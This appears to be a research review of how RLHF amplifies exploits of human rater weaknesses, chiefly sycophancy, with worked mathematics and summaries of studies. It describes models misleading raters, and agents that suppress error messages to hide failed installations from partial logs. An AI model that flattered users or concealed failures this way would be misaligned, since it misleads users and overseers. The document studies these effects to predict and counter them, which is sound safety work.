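# Predicting which human cognitive weaknesses reinforcement learning will discover and exploit

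## How human judgements train a model, and what it means to predict an exploit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a second model fitted to people's judgements, score highly. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as answering a question helpfully or writing a letter in the right tone. In 2022, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and developers have since used some version of it to train many of the leading language models.

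Training a model on human judgements works to the extent that people judge quality well, and sometimes they don't. People tire, skim, trust confident speakers and like to hear that they are right. A *weakness* is a systematic error in how people judge quality. An *exploit* is a behaviour that raises human approval through a weakness rather than through better work. The best-known exploit is sycophancy, which means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

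Psychologists and economists have studied human error for decades, and developers might be able to use their work to predict which exploits a training run will find. A forecast could start from a choice model, which is fitted to behavioural data and predicts quantitatively what people will choose or learn. It could start from a bias catalogue, which lists named biases such as anchoring (relying too much on the first number one hears) and loss aversion (minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain). Or it could start from direct measurements of what people reward when they judge a model's outputs.

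### From one comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its outputs, fit a reward model to those preferences, and optimize the language model against the reward model.

The base policy is the instruction-following model that training starts from. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Suppose a user repeats the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains and asks which exercises will unlock the rest. The base policy might produce answer A, which accepts the premise and lists five exercises, or answer B, which corrects the myth and then gives some realistic advice on memory.

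A rater reads the two answers side by side and picks the better one. Raters can be paid annotators or ordinary users, as long as their judgements are used for training. Many interfaces let them mark the strength of a preference on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before training. The winner may be incorrect, because the rater only has to prefer it to the other answer. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) takes the view that such comparisons convey very little information. In the example, the training data look the same whether a rater picks answer A because of its layout, because they share the belief, or because they are reluctant to correct a stranger.

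The reward model turns many such choices into a number for each output. The standard version uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To fit the model, developers usually take a copy of the language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the combined network to minimise −log P(winner preferred to loser), averaged over the recorded comparisons. If 60 of 100 raters pick answer A, the average loss is lowest when the formula gives 0.6, which means A's score is higher by d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90 of 100 pick A, the difference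 is about 2.2.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, with four to nine ranked responses for each. A reward model fitted to such data has to generalise from features that recur across prompts, and agreement with the user can be one of them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that the reward model can learn a rule such as "agreement is good" even from data that cover both sides of an issue.

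The last step changes the language model itself. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Without a brake this process can drift into repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the base policy. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training looks for the policy that maximises

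average score − (1/β) × KL(new policy ‖ base policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and equals zero when the two are identical. The number β is the optimization pressure. A larger β makes the penalty count less, so the model moves further toward high-scoring outputs. Lambert multiplies the penalty by β instead, so in that book a larger β keeps the model closer to the base policy. The ideal solution multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by e^(β × r) and rescales the results so they add up to one.

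Suppose there are only two possible answers, the base policy gives answer A 20 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The share of A rises to 27 per cent at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 5, and 94 per cent at β = 10, so a mild preference among raters can produce nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without further training, by drawing N responses and returning the one with the highest score. N then has the same role as β. On the same numbers, answer A has the highest score, so it is returned whenever it is drawn at least once, which happens 59 per cent of the time with four draws and 97 per cent of the time with sixteen. Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule that covers both cases, based on the covariance between the behaviour and a function of the score.

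### Quality, approval and score

The example contains three quantities that are easy to confuse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate symbol for each.

- *True quality* is what the developers want, here an accurate and useful answer. Wen and colleagues equate it with the verdict of expert evaluators who have no time limit, which costs too much to obtain for training at scale.
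- *Human approval* is the rating that an actual person gives, typically against the clock.
- The *learned score* is the reward model's cheap imitation of approval. Optimization acts directly on this number alone.

Answer B has the higher quality. Answer A has the higher approval, by 60 to 40, and a learned score that is 0.41 higher.

True quality is not always well defined. Metz and colleagues note that there may be no true reward function when outputs are a matter of taste. The claim that a model has exploited its raters is strongest for tasks with an answer key, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, and much weaker for a poem or a message of condolence.

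A model can raise the learned score without raising approval. In Lambert's example, a model repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because an accident of reward-model training gave them high scores, but nobody who reads the result likes it. Wen and colleagues cite an older case in which a summarising system, trained on an automatic measure called ROUGE, earned high scores for summaries that people could barely read. Both models exploit flaws in automatic scoring. An exploit of people also raises their approval, while quality stays the same or falls.

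Wen and colleagues regard exploiting people as both more harmful and harder to achieve than exploiting the reward model alone. Readers can discard gibberish when they recognise it, but they will act on a wrong answer that convinces them. Exploiting people is harder because the model never trains directly on their approval, so a trick that works on the reward model must also work on human readers. The penalty for diverging from the base policy has the opposite effect, making it easier to exploit people than to produce gibberish. Gibberish has a tiny probability under the base policy, so making it common requires a large divergence. An agreeable answer that the base policy already gives one time in five can become common with much less.

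Researchers can test whether a model has exploited a weakness in people or an error in the reward model by showing its outputs to fresh raters. If the raters' approval has risen along with the learned score but accuracy has not, the model has exploited a weakness in people. This test matters for long answers, which could involve either kind of exploit. Raters do approve flawed answers that are verbose, but Wen and colleagues classify one well-known example of runaway length, from a reward model trained on upvotes at the question site StackExchange, as behaviour that does not mislead anyone. Researchers cannot tell the two kinds apart from reward-model scores alone. Psychology can help predict exploits of people, and of the parts of the learned score that copy people faithfully, but it cannot predict which rare token a network will happen to overvalue.

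### Three kinds of weakness

Raters often have too little information or time to judge more than the surface qualities of a response. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, and mentions raters who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Metz and colleagues include the rater's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback. In the running example, even a careful and fair rater will mark the correction down as a mistake if they also believe the ten-per-cent claim.

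People who cannot check the substance of an answer rely on surface cues because these often accompany good answers. A patient with no medical training, for instance, trusts the doctor who answers firmly. The AISI agenda lists tone, confidence and crispness among the features by which non-experts judge experts. Lambert adds formatting habits and prefix bias, the outsized influence of a response's opening words, and mentions that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Training can make these cues less reliable, because a model can learn to supply the cue without the substance, for example by giving five numbered exercises, which look more helpful than a paragraph of correction.

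Social and emotional pull can sway raters even when they have all the relevant information and are not judging by appearance, just as a dinner guest may praise a soup they can taste is oversalted. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour the response that feels supportive or saves the user's face, even when the rater does not share the user's belief.

A single exploit can draw on all of these. Some raters choose Answer A because they believe the myth, others because they like lists, and others because they dislike contradicting people. This mixture matters for remedies as well as forecasts, because a reference book would change the votes of raters who believe the myth but not of those who dislike contradicting people. AISI lists as an open problem whether giving raters more time to reflect would help, after accounting for the smaller number of ratings they would produce.

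### Who does the judging now

Human raters are no longer the only source of reward, and for some skills they are not the main one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources in current practice: human feedback, verifiable rewards, and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks a mathematical answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. A rubric is a written list of criteria that an AI judge marks one by one. DeepSeek's R1, which made verifiable rewards famous, was trained at large scale on checkable reasoning problems, and a final stage combined such problems with ordinary preference reward models. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that rubrics and AI-generated rewards now matter in large-scale training too.

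The exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, according to the version of Lambert's book dated November 2026. AI models now write most of the example answers used for instruction training. Preference data are more mixed. Academic studies find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage. Price favours AI, because an AI judgement costs less than a cent, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt.

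Human judgement also remains the standard where no program can check the answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on creative writing without any human annotation, but one of their main results is that human readers preferred its work to the base model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

Replacing raters with AI judges does not remove human weaknesses from the training signal. A reward model fitted to human choices inherits them, and AI judges that work from written instructions show many of the same ones. These judges favour longer answers, and research reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting sway them as well as people. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports an experiment in which one answer was falsely labelled "expert" and the other "unknown". Swapping the labels shifted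 the judges' choices by 18 percentage points, while a "human" label shifted them by 7. The judges hardly ever mentioned the labels in their written reasons. This looks like human deference to authority, which a model could well have learned from human writing, though the experiment does not show where it came from.

AI judges share only some of human judges' biases. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding that AI judges mark answers down for expressing uncertainty, while human judges do not. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The usual precautions, such as pooling several judges and swapping the order of the answers, do not correct a bias that all the judges share. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human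 data are noisy but low in bias, and AI data are the reverse. A forecast based on human psychology will therefore miss some of what a model learns from an AI judge, though the AI judge's errors may be easier to measure because they are more consistent.

### Four grades of prediction

"Predicting an exploit" can mean anything from naming a broad tendency to giving a percentage. The levels below run from the loosest claim to the most exact, and each includes a forecast someone could make about the ten-per-cent example before training.

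| Grade | Forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| General class | The model will learn to exploit raters' social comfort | No exploit of that class appears |
| Specific feature | It will do so by endorsing the user's false belief | It praises the question instead, and still corrects the belief |
| Direction of change | It will endorse the belief more often than the base policy does | The rate falls or stays level |
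| Size of change | The rate will rise from 20 to about 65 per cent | The rate rises to 27 per cent, or to 94 |

A catalogue of biases can supply the general class of an exploit, but success at this level is easy. A long enough list contains an entry for almost any exploit, so a match found afterwards counts for little. A useful forecast has to be made before the exploit is found, and it has to rule out some exploits.

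Naming the specific feature requires knowledge of the model as well as of people. The optimization described above reweights responses that the base policy already gives with some probability, so it will not exploit a weakness that none of those responses trigger, however well psychologists have documented it.

Knowing that a bias exists is not enough to predict whether training will increase or decrease a behaviour. Raters like both agreement and accuracy, and either preference can win on a given set of prompts. At least under light optimisation pressure, the direction depends on the reward gap, which is the difference in average reward between responses that show the behaviour and responses that do not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person's own misconceptions then enter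 the rating. This conjecture predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Lambert lists the same question as open, and notes that separating the two roles is hardly practical in long conversations, where the rater has to keep the exchange going.

To predict the size of the change, a forecaster needs the reward gap, the base policy's starting rate and the optimization pressure. In the two-answer example, these were 0.41, 20 per cent and β = 5. A choice model fitted to the raters could in principle supply the 60 per cent figure that gives the gap of 0.41, but the developer has to supply the starting rate and the pressure. Real responses vary in score within each group, and under strong pressure a few very high-scoring ones can outweigh the average and even reverse the direction of the change.

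## Theory: which rater errors optimization amplifies

Raters make many errors, and training amplifies only some of them. Shapira and colleagues derived the condition for amplification in the idealised version of training described above, which reweights the base policy's responses by e^(β × r). They studied sycophancy, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour recognisable in a response.

### How reweighting changes the rate of a behaviour

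Let g equal 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not, so that the average of g is the rate of the behaviour. Write w for the weight e^(β × r). The rate after training is then a weighted average:

new rate = average(g × w) / average(w)

Both averages run over the base policy's responses. Subtracting the old rate, average(g), gives

change in rate = [average(g × w) − average(g) × average(w)] / average(w)

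The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and w under the base policy. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that responses showing the behaviour carry more weight on average than the others. The calculation does not depend on why raters give high scores, so training affects a behaviour they like for its flattery in the same way as one they like for its accuracy.

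Now let p be the rate in the base policy, m₁ the average weight of responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ the average weight of those that do not. The formula becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average(w)

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀.

When β is small, w is close to 1 + β × r, and the formula simplifies to

change in rate ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

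Under light pressure, the sign of the reward gap determines the direction of the change, and the factor p(1 − p) determines its speed, where p is the share of responses that show the behaviour. This factor peaks at 0.25, when half of the responses show the behaviour, and is close to zero when the behaviour is very rare or nearly universal. Shapira and colleagues point out that a base policy that gives the correct answer almost every time, whatever the user believes, has almost no variation for training to act on, so it should hardly drift toward sycophancy.

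### A worked example

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 62 per cent of comparisons, and that all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, so each one-unit increase in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.62/0.38, or about 1.63.

| Rate in the base policy | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
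|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.7% | 12% |

The raters are the same in every row, so their 62 per cent preference alone cannot predict how often the trained model will flatter. At β = 4, a model that starts out flattering in 20 per cent of its answers ends up doing so in most of them, while one that starts at 0.1 per cent does so in seven answers out of a thousand. The first model passes 50 per cent at a β of about 2.8 and the second at about 14, so a low starting rate delays an exploit without ruling it out.

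The simplified formula is good enough for the first column but poor for the later ones. Starting from 20 per cent, it gives 28 per cent at β = 1, where the exact figure is 29, and 51 per cent at β = 4, where the exact figure is 64.

Returning the best of N samples follows a similar rule with a different weight. Let U be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Shapira and colleagues prove that

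change in rate = N × covariance(g, U^(N−1))

This result is exact for the sampling procedure, whereas real training algorithms only approach the ideal that the training formula describes. The result depends only on how responses rank, not on their scores, so if every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.49. The base rate matters even more than before, because the weight on any response is at most N, which means the procedure can raise a rate at most N-fold. A behaviour that starts at 0.1 per cent reaches 0.4 per cent with four draws and needs about a thousand draws to reach 63 per cent.

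### How a few very high scores can reverse the direction

Real answers of the same kind vary in score, and the exponential weight favours the highest-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally much higher. Suppose one correcting answer in a hundred scores 3, perhaps because it explains the mistake unusually well, and the rest score 0. Correcting answers then average 0.03, so the average reward gap is 0.97 in favour of agreement.

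If agreement starts at 20 per cent, it rises to 36 per cent at β = 1, then falls to 27 per cent at β = 2 and 6 per cent at β = 3. It falls because the rare excellent correction has a weight of e^(3β), which eventually exceeds the agreeing answers' weight of e^β, even after division by a hundred to account for its rarity. Agreeing answers and corrections have equal average weight at a β of about 2.2.

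The reversal can also go the other way. Raters may prefer accurate answers on average, but a few exceptionally charming agreeable answers may still dominate under strong enough optimization. A forecast based on the average rater's average preference is therefore a forecast about light training, and how light the training must be depends on the spread of the scores.

### From rater preferences to the reward gap

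Optimization amplifies an existing reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to raters' choices in "mixed pairs," which contain one answer of each kind. Comparisons between two agreeing answers or two correcting answers help rank answers within each group but cannot create a reward gap between the groups.

Their bias statistic, B, is the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over all mixed pairs. A pair in which 62 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing answer contributes 0.49, an even split contributes 0, and a pair in which 38 per cent prefer it contributes −0.49. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, B equals the average reward gap.

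The average log-odds, B, can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 65 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreement wins 58.5 per cent of all mixed pairs, yet B is about −0.13, because the bad answer's log-odds are −6.9. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however high the overall win rate is. In this example, though, the negative B predicts the direction of change only up to a β of about 0.06. Beyond that, the many agreeable answers gain more weight than the few terrible ones lose, so agreement grows.

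The link between B and the gap can also fail when no set of scores reproduces the raters' choices. Bradley–Terry scores add up, so the margin between A and C and the margin between C and D determine the margin between A and D. Real preferences may not follow this rule. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreement slightly lower. They also prove that the gap is positive if B is positive and large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

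The same logic applies to rater preferences that have nothing to do with agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies it to the condition of the raters. Annotators under sustained strain may reward different things than rested annotators do, and a reward model would learn that preference like any other. A list of classic biases would do little to help predict this effect, because it depends on working conditions.

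### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often positive gaps occur. From a sycophancy benchmark, they took factual questions where the user reveals a mistaken view. One user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds a hesitant guess that it does. Another challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

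The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The share was slightly higher for the "are you sure?" challenges. It was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest had more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with positive gaps and fell on those with negative gaps, as the theory requires.

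This success is partly built in, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the winning responses. The result still shows that a gap measured on responses written to specification carries over to responses another model gives without such instructions. This helps forecasters, who must measure the gap before training, when they cannot yet see the final model's answers. The result confirms the direction of the drift but does not test its size.

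Shapira and colleagues warn that the 30 to 40 per cent figure may partly reflect style, because the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different content. The reward models may have scored an encouraging tone higher than a corrective one. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The figure also describes reward models, which imitate people's choices, rather than people themselves. Studies of the preference data, covered in a later section, are more direct evidence of what raters like.

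The gap favoured correction on most prompts, but in theory, training on all of them could still make a model more sycophantic. The overall change is an average over prompts, and a minority can dominate it if their gaps are wider or the base policy is less settled on them. In the same study, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from, but this single comparison does not establish that the reward gap caused the difference.

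A developer who can forecast the gap can also cancel it. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every response that agrees with a mistaken user keeps sycophancy at its original rate, with the smallest possible change to the trained policy. In the worked example, the penalty equals the gap of 0.49. This correction requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and optimization would then favor responses that exploit that program's errors as well.

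### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters discussed so far read everything they judge. Raters who assess an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training does in this case. Its rater has stable preferences and chooses by the standard Bradley–Terry formula, but must guess what the log leaves out. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption about raters, and expect real ones to do at least as badly.

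In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If it hides a failure this way, it loses another r points, because the rater dislikes concealment.

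If the log reports the drivers and then goes silent, either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −4 − r. Let q be the probability that the rater gives to the second explanation. The silent log then looks to be worth 1 − q(5 + r), while an openly logged failure is worth −4. Hiding looks better whenever

q < 5 / (5 + r)

With an extra penalty of 1, the rater would have to be more than 83 per cent sure of a cover-up before training stopped favouring cover-ups. With an extra penalty of 5, the threshold is 50 per cent. Simulated agents trained at various settings switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the threshold calculated from the formula.

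This result is encouraging because it lets us predict a specific behaviour from one measurable fact about the rater, namely what the rater assumes when nothing is reported. The error doesn't involve a standard bias, and the rater need not be gullible in general. The rater may have formed a reasonable belief from experience with earlier models, which seldom hid anything, but training changes the model while the belief stays the same. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge it correctly on average, even without looking at the log.

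Making the rater more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. Suppose CUDA is so likely to fail that the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A very suspicious rater will read a silent log as a cover-up, so training favours attempting the CUDA installation anyway, with its output visible. In another example, the agent can install a further package silently or with a long report that the rater would rather not read. If the rater trusts silence enough, the agent learns to skip the installation and let the rater assume it happened. Otherwise, it learns to produce the report. With an even chance of success and a penalty of 1 for reading the report, the agent's behaviour switches when the rater assigns a 30 per cent probability to silent success.

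Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up real value and the rater underestimates it less than the best policy, as when an employee spends the afternoon writing up the morning's work because the manager only reads reports. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the log is a fixed function of what happened, a policy trained on appearances must show at least one of these failures if it is worse than the best policy but looks better to the rater.

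A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the policy with the highest true value to the one with the highest apparent value raises apparent value and lowers true value. This difference therefore grows, which means the average overestimate has gone up, the average underestimate has gone down, or both.

Telling the training procedure what the rater believes helps, but it does not always solve the problem. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four, and the informed version found the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth because the rater's choices did not contain enough information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so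 the rater's choices between logs cannot be used to learn how the rater would value each case separately. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the same information was missing there.

Some situations have no such gap, and a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs then leads to only slightly wrong conclusions about what the rater wants. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines more generally when a gap remains, and finds that this depends on the model of the rater's beliefs, not on the rater's values. Before collecting any choices from raters, developers could therefore, in principle, find out whether those choices will be informative.

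### Errors that survive review

Lang and colleagues treat one blind spot at a time. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader argument. It considers AI agents that do safety research and whose work human researchers review, and it focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper argues that training on human approval for such tasks concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

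Keeping only approved work can reduce the number of mistakes while making those that remain harder to catch. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious mistakes, which reviewers catch 90 per cent of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 10 per cent of the time. If only approved work survives, 8 obvious and 18 subtle mistakes remain. The total has fallen by about three quarters, but the subtle share has risen from 20 to 69 per cent. A new group of equally skilled reviewers would have accepted 26 of the original 100 mistakes, and would accept about 17 of the 26 that remain. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct) has therefore risen from 26 to 65 per cent.

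The example shows why a falling error count is poor evidence that a model is becoming easier to supervise. It also suggests that we can predict which mistakes will survive training by finding out which ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that psychology can identify these. Some of a model's errors are unlike human errors, so research on how well people catch one another's mistakes may be of little use in predicting how well they catch the model's. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

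Bowkis and colleagues argue for the selection effect but do not test it experimentally, and they acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are still relatively easy to catch. The effect is hard to dispute, but its strength depends on how much reviewers' ability to catch mistakes varies by type, and on whether the model can produce the subtle ones at all. Wen and colleagues did run an experiment, measuring the false positive rate on tasks with known answers before and after training.

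### What choices alone cannot reveal

A forecaster measuring rater errors will usually start with records of raters' choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that such records alone are not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A rater who always picks the answer that agrees with them may want agreement and choose flawlessly, want correction and choose wrongly every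 time, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. More data will not show which account is right, because all three fit every possible observation equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not help here either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The three odd accounts are among the shortest, since each can be read off directly from the record of choices. Reversing both the wants and the planner of any realistic account yields an opposite account of nearly the same length. The proof assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that any realistic account must be long.

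Anchoring is one of their examples. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. To correct for anchoring, one would need to know not just that it exists but why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, how much it varies between people, and how large it is for a given individual. Bias catalogues seldom contain such figures, and the reward gap is a figure of this kind.

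The theorem is less of an obstacle to forecasting than it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can predict a person's behaviour perfectly, and show that the observer still cannot tell which parts of it are mistakes. The worked example needs only the behaviour, because if 62 per cent of raters pick the agreeing answer, training amplifies agreement whatever their reasons. The reasons matter for calling the result an exploit, which requires a standard of quality outside the choices themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a standard a normative assumption. For a question of fact, it is easy to accept the assumption that raters want the true answer.

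Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can do better by intervening than by only watching. In their setup, a user repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown chances of success, learns from the results, and favours the options that seem best. A biased user misperceives some of the results. The observer sees only the choices.

In the simplest version, the misperception is constant. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user recognises 90 per cent of the successes but mistakes 30 per cent of the failures for successes. The option then seems to succeed 60 per cent of the time. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 60 per cent of the time, and Biechy and colleagues prove that no number of observed choices can distinguish the two. In their simulations, classifiers given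 up to 800 consecutive choices identified the type of user correctly 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. An observer who could also see the true results learned to tell them apart.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more confident a biased user is in an option, the more of its failures they explain away. If the observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two types apart with high reliability. A procedure that waited for users to choose the option themselves took 27 rounds.

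The result does not escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The observer chooses between two models of the user that the researchers specified in advance, and both make the normative assumption that the user wants the option to succeed. Forced failures can also be useless against a constant misperception, and it remains an open question whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues tested only simulated users. They concede that sixteen consecutive failures would drive real people away, and they would strictly prohibit inventing results in practice.

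Someone who sees only raters' choices may never be able to tell how errors distort them, but someone who also knows the correct answers can measure the distortion. Developers can do this by giving raters some questions with known answers and varying whether the wrong answer agrees with the user.

### What a forecast needs

The size of the rater error is the only input to the forecast that psychology might supply. It must be expressed in log-odds, for comparisons between responses that show the behaviour and responses that do not, on the kind of prompt the developer will train on. If the raters see only part of the work, the forecaster must also know what they assume about the rest.

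The developer can sample from the base policy to estimate how often it shows the behaviour, but rare behaviours require many samples. If a behaviour occurs once per thousand responses on average, a sample of a thousand has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no examples, and the table above shows that heavy training can still raise the behaviour's frequency to 12 per cent.

The upper tail of the rewards is the hardest input to measure. In the reversal example, one correcting answer in a hundred determined the outcome at high optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues drew 64 correcting answers for each prompt, and slightly more than half of samples that size would contain no such answer. The forecaster would then measure a gap of 1.00 instead of the true 0.97, an error too small to notice. At β = 3, the forecaster would predict that agreement rises from 20 to 83 per cent, when it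 actually falls to 6.

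## Laboratory experiments: algorithms trained to steer human choices

The theory above describes what training does to a behaviour once raters' responses to it have been measured, but someone must first think of the behaviour. If a choice model predicts what people will do in many situations, an algorithm can instead use it to search for situations in which people make mistakes, and researchers can then test these on real people. Several groups have done this, mostly with very simple games.

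Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) worked out the basic method in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained an algorithm, which they called an adversary, to steer people's choices toward a target. Training it on live players would have taken far too long, so they used a model that imitated them.

### Training on imitation players

The researchers first have people play a game in its ordinary form. They then train a recurrent neural network on the records to predict each player's next move from everything that has happened so far. The network summarizes the player's history in a small set of numbers that it updates each round. Dezfouli and colleagues used between three and ten, depending on the game.

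The researchers then freeze the network that imitates human players and train the adversary against it with reinforcement learning. The adversary controls part of the game, such as which button pays out, and earns a reward when the network does what the researchers want. An early payout can affect choices many rounds later, so the adversary has to learn a plan for the whole game.

Finally, the adversary plays against new people. In two of the three games, the frozen network takes in each person's moves and passes its updated summary to the adversary, which uses it to choose its next step.

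RLHF has much the same structure, since developers also fit a model to records of human behaviour and then optimize against it. However, a reward model predicts a single judgement, while this network also predicts how a player's behaviour changes with experience.

### Hiding rewards in a two-option game

In the first game, a player chooses between two squares a hundred times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face shows whether the player has won a cent. The adversary tries to make the player choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. Over the hundred rounds, it has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, always before the player chooses. The player never finds out what the other square would have paid.

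Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 484 people's records and tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited online. These people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, although both squares held the same number of rewards. The adversary had done better against the imitation player, which chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time.

The researchers worked out the adversary's tactics from simulated games. It usually started with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player settled there, it began placing rewards on the other square, where the player would not collect them. It also rewarded the target less often, since occasional rewards were enough to keep the player there and it could save the rest for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

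The adversary could also adapt to a player's habits. One simulated player tended to return to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary put rewards on the other square in those rounds, so the player kept missing them.

Standard catalogues of biases do not list this weakness. The players draw a fairly sensible conclusion from what they have seen, but the adversary has made that evidence unrepresentative. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the choice tendencies behind such tactics as implicit generalisations of traditional cognitive biases, and leave the exact relationship between the two to future research. The weakness also resembles one that Lang and colleagues analysed, in which a rater sees only part of an agent's work and guesses the rest.

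### Inducing slips and building trust

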